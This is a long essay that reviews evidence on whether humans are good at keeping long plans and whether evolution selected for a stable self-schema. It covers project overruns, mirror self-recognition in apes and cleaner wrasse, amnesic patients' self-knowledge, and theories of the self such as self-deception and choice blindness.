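Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 large transport projects and found that about nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. In a later collection of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, Flyvbjerg found that only 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time.

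Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often underestimate costs on purpose, because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval. Overruns that arise this way are evidence of successful lobbying. The transport study also included only completed projects, so it cannot show how often people abandon projects. Overruns are therefore weak evidence that people lose sight of their goals.

### Long projects that people finish

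Many people complete projects that take years. In the United States, about three in five students who start college finish a degree or certificate within six years. Most parents raise their children to adulthood. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem, mostly in secret, for about seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim that humans are bad at coherence.

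But people in these cases also rely on outside support, not only on their own memory and resolve. A student has a timetable, exam dates, fees and classmates who notice when she is absent. A parent has a child who complains when meals are late. Even Wiles had written notes, a university salary and centuries of published mathematics, and he repaired a serious gap in his proof with Richard Taylor's help.

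Rummel and colleagues measured how much simpler supports helped. Before the five days of messages, participants listed what they intended to do each day. Afterwards, they reported what they had done and whether they had used an external memory aid, such as a calendar or a sticky note. Using an aid multiplied the odds of completing an intention by about 2.4, which would raise an even chance to about 70 per cent. Each extra day between listing an intention and its planned day reduced the odds by about 15 per cent. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, made no detectable difference.

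People may use reminders mainly for things they are already determined to do. The analysis took account of how important they considered each intention, but this may not remove the problem completely. In laboratory experiments, people also carry out more of their intentions when they can use reminders, which makes it more likely that the reminders themselves help. Sheeran and Webb add that recording progress makes people more likely to achieve their goals, though few people regularly check their bank balance or track what they eat.

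Deadlines can help too. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest. Students allowed to set their own deadlines often did so, even though missing one cost them money. But they did not space the deadlines well enough to get the full benefit.

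Contracts can protect a plan from a later change of mind. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered some customers of a Philippine bank an account from which they could not withdraw money until a date they had chosen or until they had saved a sum they had chosen. Although only 28 per cent accepted, after a year average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

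### People without supports

There is little direct evidence of how well people would carry out long plans alone, because researchers can hardly take away someone's calendar, employer and relatives for a year. Online courses offer a partial comparison with college. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that about 3 per cent of participants in free courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed them in 2017–18. Among those who had paid for a certificate, 46 per cent did. But many of those who didn't pay probably enrolled out of curiosity and never meant to finish, and people who pay are likely to be more determined from the start.

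In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months in a cave without a clock or daylight. When his colleagues told him on 14 September that the experiment was over, he thought it was 20 August. Foragers could see the sun and the seasons, so they would not have made this mistake, but the case shows how much a person's sense of time can depend on outside signals.

The premise that humans are poor at coherence is therefore roughly right for people who rely on memory alone to keep a private resolution. It is much less accurate for people who have deadlines, written plans and others expecting results, as experts usually do during a month of work. Performance with these supports does not show how coherent the unaided brain evolved to be. But people make and use the supports themselves, and someone who sets a reminder in March for a task in June has shown foresight.

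### Organisations

An organisation can pursue a goal for longer than any of its members can. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century, leaving the towers unfinished. Work resumed in 1842 and ended in 1880. No one had kept to the goal throughout those 632 years, and for almost three centuries there was hardly any building. The nineteenth-century builders could follow the original design because a medieval parchment drawing of the west front had been rediscovered before they began.

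Bratman's theory covers some group activity, because people can share an intention, such as planting and looking after a community garden. But many workers on a cathedral didn't need to share an intention to build it. They needed only to cut the next stone and collect their wages. An organisation can also be less coherent than the people in it, as when a new government cancels a railway that all its engineers still want to finish. Neither the cathedral nor the railway is much evidence of how coherent natural selection made individual humans.

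## Kinds of self-model in humans and animals

A stable self-schema may help people keep to their plans, but psychologists and biologists also use the word "self" for much simpler abilities. Some call a small reef fish self-aware because it scrapes its throat after seeing a mark there in a mirror, although this behaviour does not suggest that the fish has any view of its own character.

At least five abilities count as kinds of self-model. An animal may distinguish the movements it causes from those caused by something else, or know its body as an object with a size and weight. It may recognise its own image. It may represent itself as the same individual that existed last month and will next month, or have lasting beliefs about its own traits.

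### Self-caused movement

One kind of self-model is only a prediction of how one's own movements will change what one senses. When a person turns her eyes, the image on each retina moves, yet the room seems to stay still. If she presses gently on the corner of one eye, the room seems to jump. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts how its commands to the eye muscles will change what she sees, and discounts that change. On this account, the room seems to jump because her finger moves the eye without any such command, so the brain does not discount the change.

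Insects make such predictions too. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a drone fly's head 180 degrees and fixed it there, which put its left eye on the right. When the fly tried to walk, it turned in tight circles. The scene now moved the opposite way from normal whenever the fly turned, and its attempts to correct the difference made it turn further. The circling shows that flies do not ignore what they see while turning.

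In a harder test, an animal moves a cursor on a screen and has to tell it apart from one that it does not control. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) cites evidence that some macaques can do this. Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga found that chimpanzees can too, even when the other cursor replays movements they made earlier. All these tests concern what an animal is doing at that moment.

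### The body as an object

De Waal points out that a monkey needs to know whether a branch will carry his weight before he lands on it. Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik tested this kind of knowledge in 12 Asian elephants in 2017. An elephant stood on a mat and had to hand a stick to a person. When a rope tied the stick to the mat, the elephant had to step off the mat before it could pass the stick over. The elephants stepped off in about 42 of 48 trials on average, compared with about 3 of 48 when the stick was loose.

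In one test of whether animals recognize their own body as an obstacle, elephants had to step off a mat before they could hand over a stick attached to it. Toddlers begin to pass similar tests in their second year, and dogs leave a mat sooner if their toy is fastened to it. An animal might learn to move its feet whenever something feels stuck, without representing its body as the obstacle. But the elephants rarely stepped off when the stick was loose, so they were not stepping off out of habit.

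### The mark test

Gordon Gallup devised the best-known test of self-recognition. In 1970 he gave four wild-born chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they threatened their reflections, but later they used the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and put a red dye, which they could not feel or smell, above one eye and on the opposite ear. They rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, then touched them repeatedly. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not touch their marks in the first half-hour.

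Most human children pass the mirror mark test by the age of two, according to *Three Levels of Consciousness* (Wechsler, 2019). That figure comes mainly from Western countries. When Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, only two touched or removed the mark. Many of the others stood still and stared. It is very unlikely that nearly all these children lacked a sense of self, so a child can fail because of how they react to a strange situation.

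*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) compiles the results for the species with the strongest claims to mirror self-recognition.

| Species | Animals tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% |
| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% |
| Orangutan | 6 | About 50% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | All |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 |
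| Magpie | 5 | 2 |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 17 |

The result for elephants depends on one animal, which touched a visible mark on one side of her head but not an invisible mark on the other side. Wechsler notes that two elephants in an earlier study showed no sign of recognising themselves.

The magpie result is even weaker. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, put a sticker on each bird's throat, where the bird could see it only in a mirror. Two of the five magpies scratched or pecked at the area more often when the sticker was brightly coloured and a mirror was present, and they stopped once the sticker came off. They responded much less to a black sticker, which hardly showed against their black feathers, so touch alone cannot explain the result.

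In 2020, a close replication with more magpies failed. During the mark test, the birds directed more actions at themselves in front of plain cardboard than in front of the mirror. They were wild-caught, while the original birds had grown up in captivity, which may have affected the result. But *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) also found no evidence of self-recognition in ravens, carrion crows or azure-winged magpies. Until someone repeats the 2008 result, two birds are too few to show that magpies as a species recognise themselves.

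### Cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off the skin of other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark, which looked like a parasite, under the throat skin of four wrasse and reported the results in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019). A wrasse cannot touch its own throat, but three of the four passed the test by scraping their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing the mark in a mirror.

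Gallup rejected this. Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* quotes him as saying that wrasse have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with marks like these. He suggested that they might have mistaken their reflection for another fish and been signalling to it that it had a parasite. He accepts the evidence only for chimpanzees, orangutans and humans.

De Waal worried instead that the injection might irritate the skin. Rhesus macaques normally fail the mark test, but some used a mirror to groom around head implants that they could presumably feel. Perhaps wrasse, too, need to feel a mark as well as see it. He also pointed out that many fish scrape themselves even without a mirror, so he would have been more convinced by a behaviour that occurs only with one.

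In the 2022 experiments, Kohda and colleagues tried to answer both critics. All 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none did without the mirror. The six that also received blue and green marks did not scrape those. When the researchers injected the mark deeper, fish scraped with or without a mirror, so the usual shallow mark probably does not itch much. Six marked fish that could see another marked fish through glass did not scrape, which counts against Gallup's idea that scraping is a signal.

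Photographs provide stronger evidence, because they do not move when the fish moves. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) first tested fish that had never seen a mirror, showing each a photograph of itself and one of a stranger. The fish attacked both about 25 times in five minutes. Ten fish then passed the mirror test and saw four photographs, two of which combined one fish's face with another's body.

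| Photograph | Aggressive acts in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Own face and body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face and body | 20.2 |

The fish therefore seemed to remember a particular face. In another experiment, eight fish attacked a photograph of a real neighbour 9.1 times and their own only 1.5 times, which suggests that they did not mistake their own face for that of a familiar neighbour who never caused trouble. Eight more fish, with no marks on their bodies, saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat. Six then scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing a photograph of themselves without the mark or of a familiar fish with it.

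De Waal's objection does not apply to this last experiment, because the fish had nothing to feel. The effect was small, though. One fish accounted for 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once. Still, neither a signal to another fish nor an itch explains these results well, and cleaner wrasse seem more likely than not to connect the image with their own bodies. Independent laboratories need to repeat the photograph experiment.

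### Newer results and the gradualist view

In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse before the fish had ever seen a mirror. Six tried to scrape off the mark within two hours. They first approached the mirror and watched the reflection as they moved, and scraped only after they had stopped doing this. Sogawa and colleagues argue that such fast recognition means the fish already had a sense of self.

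Gallup and his colleague James Anderson expect animals without mirror experience to fail the mirror test at first, as Gallup's two inexperienced chimpanzees did. When five of nine inexperienced wrasse scraped their throats in the 2022 experiments, Kohda and colleagues predicted that sceptics would see this as evidence against self-recognition. The speed of the response does not show whether the fish recognised themselves, because animals can learn some associations in one trial, and these fish had plenty of time to notice that the reflection moved as they did.

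*Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) analyses recordings from 2001 of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two showed enough interest in the mirror to receive mark tests. Natasha, an adult, passed one of the 13 tests the researchers could analyse. In that test, after her trainers marked her behind the right ear, she turned that side to the mirror for 85 per cent of her time there, compared with 35 per cent before. Her daughter passed none of her 15 tests. With so many attempts, one success could easily be a coincidence.

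De Waal thinks it is a mistake to divide animals into those with a self and those without. In his view, self-awareness develops layer by layer, like an onion. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with a strange monkey, so they evidently did not take it for a stranger. Other monkeys use mirrors to find hidden food. In 2019 he placed the wrasse with monkeys, below the apes. The photograph results weaken his reason for that ranking, but they fit his general view that self-awareness comes in degrees.

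To pass the mirror test, an animal has to connect an image with its body as it is now. It does not need to believe that it is brave or patient, or know how it behaved last spring, so passing is not evidence of a lasting self-schema in any species. The photograph study shows at most that a wrasse also remembers its own face. Some people with severe face blindness cannot pick out their own photographs but can describe their characters well, so people can know their own character without recognizing their own face.

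### A self extended in time

Children who can find a mark on their face using a mirror often cannot find one using a film from a few minutes earlier. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues filmed children aged two to four playing a game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. About three minutes later, each child watched the film, which showed the experimenter putting the sticker on. Most four-year-olds reached up to remove it, but few of the younger children did. More of the younger children reached up when they saw themselves on live video. One three-year-old said the girl on the screen was Jennifer, her own name, then asked why the girl was wearing her shirt.

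Povinelli thought that younger children do not yet understand that what happened to them a few minutes ago affects them now. He and Bridgett Simon tested this in 1998 by showing some children a film from a few minutes earlier and others a film from a week earlier. Four- and five-year-olds reached up more often after the recent film, as expected if they understood that only a recent sticker was likely to still be there. Three-year-olds reached up about equally often after either film.

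The younger children's difficulty may have more to do with video than with the self. Suddendorf found that three-year-olds also had trouble using delayed video to learn where an object was. Michiko Miyazaki and Kazuo Hiraki found that most three-year-olds missed the sticker when the video was delayed by only two seconds, probably because the image no longer moved when they did. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that mirror recognition does not require an extended self than they are that such a self appears at four.

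Researchers do not yet have a good test of whether animals that cannot talk represent themselves as continuing through time, so it is too early to conclude, as Wechsler does, that only humans do. Great apes have remembered where to find a tool almost a year after a single event, and Satoshi Hirata and colleagues reported in 2017 that some chimpanzees recognised themselves in video delayed by a few seconds. Neither result shows that apes represent themselves in this way, because an ape can remember where a tool is without representing itself as the one who saw someone hide it, and a delay of a few seconds is very short.

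### Self-schemas

The psychologist Hazel Markus introduced the term "self-schema" in 1977. She asked female students to rate how independent or dependent they were and how important this was to their view of themselves. She then selected 48 of them, in three groups of 16. The first group considered themselves independent and the second dependent, and both thought this important. The third group put themselves in the middle and thought it less important.

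A few weeks later, the women saw adjectives one at a time and pressed a button marked "me" or "not me". The independent women pressed "me" faster for words such as "assertive" than for words such as "obliging". The dependent women showed the opposite pattern, and the others were about equally fast with both. Women with a clear view of themselves could also give more examples of past behaviour to support their choices. When Markus later gave them false test results that contradicted this view, they were less willing than the others to believe the results.

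The experiments show that some beliefs about oneself are organised, easy to retrieve and resistant to change, but not that the beliefs were accurate or affected what the women did outside the laboratory.

No other species has passed such a test, but the test also requires language. Many animals have stable personalities. For example, a great tit that explores boldly one month tends to do so the next, but it need not represent itself as bold. Animals that have just lost a fight are often less willing to start another. This could mean they have lowered their estimate of their own strength, though a lasting change in hormones would have the same effect.

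### Knowing one's character without remembering one's life

People seem able to judge their own personality even when they can't remember their recent past. The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues tested this with W.J., a student who had lost her memory of the previous several months, including her whole time at college, after a head injury. She rated her personality while she had amnesia and again after she had recovered. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for healthy students who rated themselves twice.

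Two sets of self-ratings will correlate fairly highly if the person describes herself as kind and honest in both. But W.J. also rated what she had been like at school, and the ratings she gave during her amnesia matched her personality at college more closely than her personality at school. She therefore knew how she had changed at college, although she could remember nothing that had happened there.

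K.C., the patient who could neither remember events from his life nor imagine the next day, provides similar evidence. His accident had changed his personality from outgoing to quiet. When Tulving asked him to describe himself, his answers largely agreed with his mother's description of his new personality. He must have learnt about the change after the accident, although he could not remember any occasion on which he had been quiet.

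Another of Klein's patients, D.B., had lost his memories after a heart attack cut off the oxygen to his brain. He described his character consistently, and his daughter largely agreed. He could discuss problems the world would face, but could say little about what he himself might do in the future. These are single cases, but each suggests that a person can have a working self-schema and still lack episodic foresight.

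A self-schema can also become outdated as a person changes. Klein and colleagues described K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who rated herself consistently, but whose ratings matched what her family said she had been like before the illness, not what she was like at the time. Her self-schema stayed stable while she changed, which made it a less useful guide to what she would do.

### People who do not live a story

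In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson argued that some people do not understand their lives as a story in which they are the main character, although many philosophers and psychologists believe that everyone does. He described "Diachronic" people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, and "Episodic" people, who do not. He considered himself Episodic. He knew that he had had a childhood as a human being, but he did not feel that it had happened to the self he was now.

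Strawson's evidence came from his own experience and from writers such as Montaigne, so it cannot show how common Episodic people are. Marya Schechtman, who defends a narrative view, argues that a person's story can be implicit in how she understands what she is doing. Strawson objects to such broad definitions. If making coffee counts as living a story because it requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order, then the claim that everyone lives a story is true but trivial.

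Strawson has nevertheless written several long books, including *Selves* (2009). If he describes his experience accurately, a person can finish work that takes years without feeling that they are the same self throughout. A study by Daniela Palombo and colleagues makes this more plausible. They described three healthy adults who had never been able to relive events from their own past but had otherwise normal mental abilities and managed their daily lives well.

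### What a plan lasting months requires

Long-range planning does not require the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror. Blind people, for example, plan long journeys. The evidence from animals also gives no reason to think that the two abilities go together. Ravens have saved tools for the next day but have not passed the mark test of mirror self-recognition, while cleaner wrasse have passed it but have not been shown to plan for the next day.

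Someone planning an expedition on foot needs to distinguish his own movements from other movements to walk, but not to plan. A paralysed person can plan an expedition for others to carry out. Knowledge of his body matters more for planning, because he has to know roughly how far he can walk in a day with a heavy pack. He could get this from a record of earlier walks, which might be more reliable than his own impression.

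He does need some representation of himself over time. When he buys a tent in April, he has to understand that he himself will sleep in it, and in August he has to recognise the plan as his own and know what is left to do. He can understand this as a fact, as Strawson does, without feeling connected to the man in the tent. But K.C. would wait for a larger sum of money and still could not picture the next day, so it seems that a person also has to be able to work out what he will face, which most people do partly by imagining it.

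Written records can partly replace memory. After Eva Svoboda, Brian Richards and colleagues taught people with severe memory impairments to use smartphone calendars, those people carried out more of the tasks they had planned. Someone had to decide what went into the calendar, so this is better evidence about following a plan than about making one.

The walker can do without a self-schema if other people organise the trip and keep him to it. If he plans alone, a self-schema can help. Thinking of himself as someone who finishes things may keep him going in the rain, and knowing that he usually puts things off gives him a reason to book his accommodation in April. But he needs accurate beliefs about himself to choose a realistic plan. If his self-schema is so stable that he still thinks of himself as the athlete he was at twenty, he will plan days that are too long.

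## Whether a stable self-schema was selected for

The commenter in Ngo's thread who doubted that evolution had made people good at long plans still granted that it had strongly selected for a persistent self-schema and steady patterns of behaviour. Natural selection could have favoured the steady behaviour without favouring the self-schema, since a woman can keep her temper as well at forty as she did at twenty without believing that she is even-tempered.

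### Consistent behaviour without a self-schema

Biologists use a quantity called repeatability to measure how consistently individuals differ from one another:

R = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

V_b is the variance between individuals, and V_w is the variance within each individual across observations. Suppose a researcher counts how often each of 50 crickets attacks a rival, then counts again a week later. R is 1 if some crickets attack more than others and each attacks exactly as often as before, and 0 if a cricket's first count does not predict its second.

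In 2009 Alison Bell and colleagues combined 759 published estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species, leaving out domestic and zoo animals. The average was 0.37, so lasting differences between individuals accounted for a little over a third of the variation in behaviour. The species included crickets, spiders, frogs, fish and birds, and there was no clear overall difference between vertebrates and invertebrates. Aggression was among the most repeatable behaviours and mate preference among the least. Only 69 of the estimates covered more than a year. When the researchers excluded two very large studies, animals were less consistent over long intervals than over short ones.

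Genes, size, hormones and stable surroundings can all keep a cricket's behaviour steady, and nobody supposes that it fights because it sees itself as a fighter.

Humans look more consistent than this. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured personality more than once. Measurements taken about seven years apart correlated at 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at about age thirty and 0.74 between fifty and seventy.

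Much of the gap may come from the way researchers measure the two. A personality questionnaire asks about behaviour on many occasions, while an animal study often counts one behaviour on one day. Averaging k observations of each individual raises repeatability to

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

With R at 0.37 and five observations, the formula gives 1.85 / 2.48, or 0.75, which is about the figure for middle-aged people. The formula assumes that individuals do not really change between measurements, so it overestimates how consistent animals are over several years. Still, the human figures alone are no reason to think people need a special mechanism to stay the same.

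Most of the human scores also come from people rating themselves, so a stable score could reflect stable behaviour or just a stable belief about it. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found that people's ratings of their husbands or wives were also very stable over six years. This suggests that the behaviour itself is fairly steady, although a spouse can hold on to an outdated opinion too.

Selection has probably acted on some of these lasting differences. In 2008 Brian Smith and Daniel Blumstein combined studies of personality and reproduction in animals and found that bolder individuals tended to reproduce more but survive less well.

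### Heavy apes on thin branches

Hypotheses about how animals came to represent themselves begin with something much simpler than a self-schema. *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* (Povinelli and Cant, 1995) proposed that the ability to think of oneself evolved in apes that were too heavy for the trees they lived in. A small monkey can jump onto the end of a branch and hold on when it bends. *The Tarzan Syndrome*, Wright's magazine account of the hypothesis, describes how an orangutan, which can weigh more than 80 kilograms, spreads its weight over several branches and vines and rocks a tree until it sways close enough to the next one.

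Routine movements would often fail such an animal, and a fall could kill it. On this account, apes survived better if they could represent their own bodies as the cause of the branches' movements. Povinelli based the idea partly on the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that infants become aware of their own actions when familiar movements fail to get them what they want.

The hypothesis predicts that humans and great apes should recognise themselves in mirrors, while monkeys and gibbons, which are much lighter, should not. In an experiment that seemed to support this, gibbons with paint on their foreheads mostly looked or reached behind the mirror, as if for another gibbon (University of Queensland, 2009). If gibbons lack the ability and great apes share it, it probably arose between 18 million years ago, when the gibbon line split off, and 14 million years ago, when the last common ancestor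 of the great apes lived.

But *Siamangs (Hylobates syndactylus) Recognize their Mirror Image* argues that siamangs, the largest gibbons, use a mirror to examine their own faces even though they rarely pass the mark test. De Waal told Wright that some spider monkeys climb in ways as complex as anything orangutans do. Cleaner wrasse, which probably connect a mirror image with their own bodies, do not climb. The hypothesis could still be right about apes if the ability evolved more than once, but the pattern that first made it attractive is less clear than it was in 1995. Povinelli himself told Wright that having the only available explanation did not make it correct.

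Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains knowledge of one's body, not of one's character. An ape also has to keep revising this knowledge as it grows. Chappell, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Gap Crossing Behaviour in Bornean Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus wurmbii)*, found that young orangutans already use demanding techniques to cross gaps between trees before they are weaned. Adult males are about ten times the size of infants that have just begun to move around alone, so a male that still judged branches by his infant size would soon fall.

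### The symbolic self

Constantine Sedikides and John Skowronski proposed in 1997 that selection favoured a "symbolic self", meaning abstract knowledge about oneself that one can put into words. This concept is much closer to a self-schema. They argued that human ancestors came to depend on groups because food was hard to get and predators were dangerous. In their account, those who could think about their own abilities and their place in the group then did better.

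Sedikides, Skowronski and Dunbar (2006) predicted that species closely related to humans should have at least the beginnings of a symbolic self, because evolution mostly reworks what already exists. Skowronski and Sedikides (2017), in *On the Evolution of the Human Self*, returned to the thesis after twenty years and found it better supported. They cited evidence that other animals remember events and can tell which movements they themselves cause. They also moved their date for the first elements of a human-like self from about 100,000 years ago to perhaps 300,000, partly because archaeologists had found older beads and pigments.

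The evidence grew partly because they broadened the definition. In 2017 they adopted a list of seven kinds of self-knowledge, which includes recognising one's own body and feeling that one's actions are one's own. Only two of the seven, knowledge of one's traits and knowledge of facts about one's life, belong to the symbolic self as they first described it. A jay that remembers how long ago it hid a worm is evidence about the other five. Beads suggest that people cared how they looked to one another, but a person can wear beads without having a lasting view of her own character.

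Skowronski and Sedikides also argue that a well-formed self is useful, because people with schizophrenia or autism, who may have a disrupted sense of self, often have more difficulty in daily life. But these conditions also affect much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sense of self. Skowronski and Sedikides accept that the self might be a by-product that emerges from enough neurons with the right connections, even if selection favoured those neurons for other reasons.

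Their genetic evidence is also weak. They cite a link between variants of the oxytocin receptor gene and self-esteem, but links between a single preselected gene and a complex trait have often failed to replicate. Moreover, self-esteem reflects how favourably people see themselves rather than how stable that view is.

### Being predictable to others

A stable self may be an advantage because of how other people respond to it. In 2011, Max Wolf, Sander van Doorn and Franz Weissing modelled a simple version of this, in which animals compete for food and can either fight or give way. If some animals track how others have behaved and avoid known fighters, a fighter gains by continuing to fight. Consistent behaviour in turn makes tracking worthwhile, so the two can evolve together. But the model requires only consistent behaviour, and its animals have no beliefs about themselves.

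A belief about oneself has more uses in humans, who tell one another what they are like and demand explanations from anyone who acts otherwise. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people make one another easier to predict through teaching, imitation and social pressure, and that they also try to live up to their own descriptions of themselves. A woman who tells her neighbours that she always repays what she borrows gives them a reason to lend to her, and grounds for complaint if she fails to repay. If she believes it herself, she is more likely to repay when nobody reminds her.

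On this hypothesis, people should want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. William Swann and colleagues found some evidence for this when they let students with a low opinion of themselves choose whom to meet. Most preferred a person who had judged them unfavourably to one who had judged them well. However, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) concluded in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, from the research then available, that people's motives to improve and protect a good opinion of themselves are stronger than their motive to confirm the opinion they already have. If they are right, making a person predictable cannot be the only function of a self-image.

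### A self-image that persuades

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that selection might favour self-deception because people who believe their own exaggerations are less likely to give themselves away. The psychologist Robert Kurzban later compared the part of the mind that speaks for a person to a government press secretary, who presents events favourably and may do so better without knowing the unfavourable facts.

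Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in 2019. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learnt that they could earn money by convincing other people that they had done well. They became more confident in their performance than participants who did not yet know this. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive when they met their interviewers. The experiment supports both steps of Trivers's argument, though it lasted only minutes and involved small sums.

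The persuasion account gives less reason to expect the self-image to last. With Egon Tripodi, the same researchers studied debating competitions that randomly assign each team a side to defend. Debaters moved towards the view they had to argue for. If beliefs serve to persuade others, they should change whenever a different story would be more persuasive, and stay the same only when the audience remembers the previous story. The audience's memory might have been a strong constraint in a small band of foragers who had known one another since childhood.

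### A by-product, or something people learn

A self-schema might also have arisen without being selected for. A child who learns to call other people brave or lazy can apply the same words to herself, and selection could have favoured language and memory for their many other uses. Language might not even have been essential. The psychologist Merlin Donald has argued that *Homo erectus* communicated by gesture and mime before anyone could speak. If so, people could have used a grimace to show one another that someone was bad-tempered, and that person could have learnt his reputation from how they treated him.

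If the self-schema is a by-product of this kind, people should store knowledge of themselves in much the same way as knowledge of others. Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson reviewed memory experiments in which participants judged whether words described themselves. Participants remembered these words better than words they had judged in other ways, but the advantage was smaller when the other task was judging whether words described someone they knew well. This fits the by-product account. The account has more trouble explaining why a side effect of language would matter so much to people that the women in Hazel Markus's experiments resisted test results that contradicted their view of themselves.

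Culture could supply the motive, if parents, schools and employers expect people to have a definite character and reward them for keeping to it. If so, people should be more consistent in some societies than in others. Chie Kanagawa, Susan Cross and Hazel Markus asked Japanese and American students to describe themselves while alone, with another student, in a group or with a professor. The Japanese students' descriptions varied more depending on who was present. Vivian Vignoles and colleagues later surveyed more than 7,000 adults from 55 cultural groups. The groups again differed in how consistent people said they were across situations, but the differences did not follow a simple division between East and West.

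Tammy English and Serena Chen found that Asian Americans described themselves less consistently from one relationship to another than European Americans did, but their descriptions within any one relationship were about as stable over time. A man may see himself as quiet with his parents and talkative with his friends, and still see himself in both ways a year later. Culture therefore seems to affect what people keep stable in their self-descriptions more than whether they keep anything stable, at least among people living in the same country.

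### Memories that follow the present

Part of the stability that people see in themselves comes from misremembering. The political scientist Gregory Markus used a survey that asked the same Americans about political issues in 1973 and 1982, and in 1982 also asked them to recall their 1973 answers. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers.

An earlier experiment produced the same effect within days. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked school students for their views on busing children to other districts to achieve racial balance. They later put the students in discussion groups, each with a well-prepared ally of the experimenters who argued against the group's view. Many students changed their minds and then recalled that they had always held something like their new opinion.

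People do not always remember themselves as unchanged, however. Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a study skills course that did little for their grades. Afterwards, the students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it seem that the course had worked. Ross argues that people who cannot recall how they used to be start from how they are now and adjust for any change they expect. They expect their politics to stay the same, but they expect a course to improve their skills.

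### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Many of the others explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

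Moral opinions matter more to people's idea of themselves than the faces of strangers do. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had answered. When the participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed positions, and many argued for it. In a 2018 study of political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues found that people who had accepted altered answers still leaned towards them a week later.

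The participants evidently inferred some of their opinions from what they took to be their own behaviour. But the experiments changed single answers, many of them to questions on which participants may never have had a firm view. Nobody has convinced a shy person that she is very outgoing by altering a form. The results are compatible with people having a few central beliefs about themselves that resist change and many others that they make up when asked.

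Revised memories can also hide incoherence over time. A man who gives up a plan to become a doctor, and then wrongly remembers that he never really wanted to be one, will feel that he has been consistent. People's belief that they are consistent is therefore poor evidence that they have kept to their goals.

### Whether a constructed self counts against selection

These findings count heavily against the idea that selection favoured an accurate, lasting record of one's character, but not against the idea that it favoured a good reputation. Someone who seems to have held the same principles for years is easier to trust, and someone who believes in her own consistency can defend it without visibly lying. On this account, people should remember themselves as steady when steadiness improves their reputation and as having improved when improvement does, which is roughly what Gregory Markus and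 Conway and Ross found.

But Ross's explanation predicts the same errors without reference to reputation. People use what they expect to fill gaps in all kinds of memories, including memories of stories and of other people. A better test would be to tell some participants in advance that they will have to defend their past opinions to others. If their memories were more flattering or more consistent than those of participants who expected no audience, reputation would explain a difference that ordinary forgetting does not.

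The proposals also differ in how much they have to do with a self-schema.

| Proposal | What selection favoured | Does it require lasting beliefs about one's character? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy apes | Knowing how one's body affects the branches | No |
| Symbolic self | Judging one's abilities and place in a group | Yes, but they should change as the person does |
| Predictability | Keeping to what others expect | Only if people hold themselves to their own descriptions |
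| Persuasion | Convincing others of one's merits | Only as far as the audience remembers |
| By-product | Language and memory, for other uses | No; the beliefs appear without being selected for |
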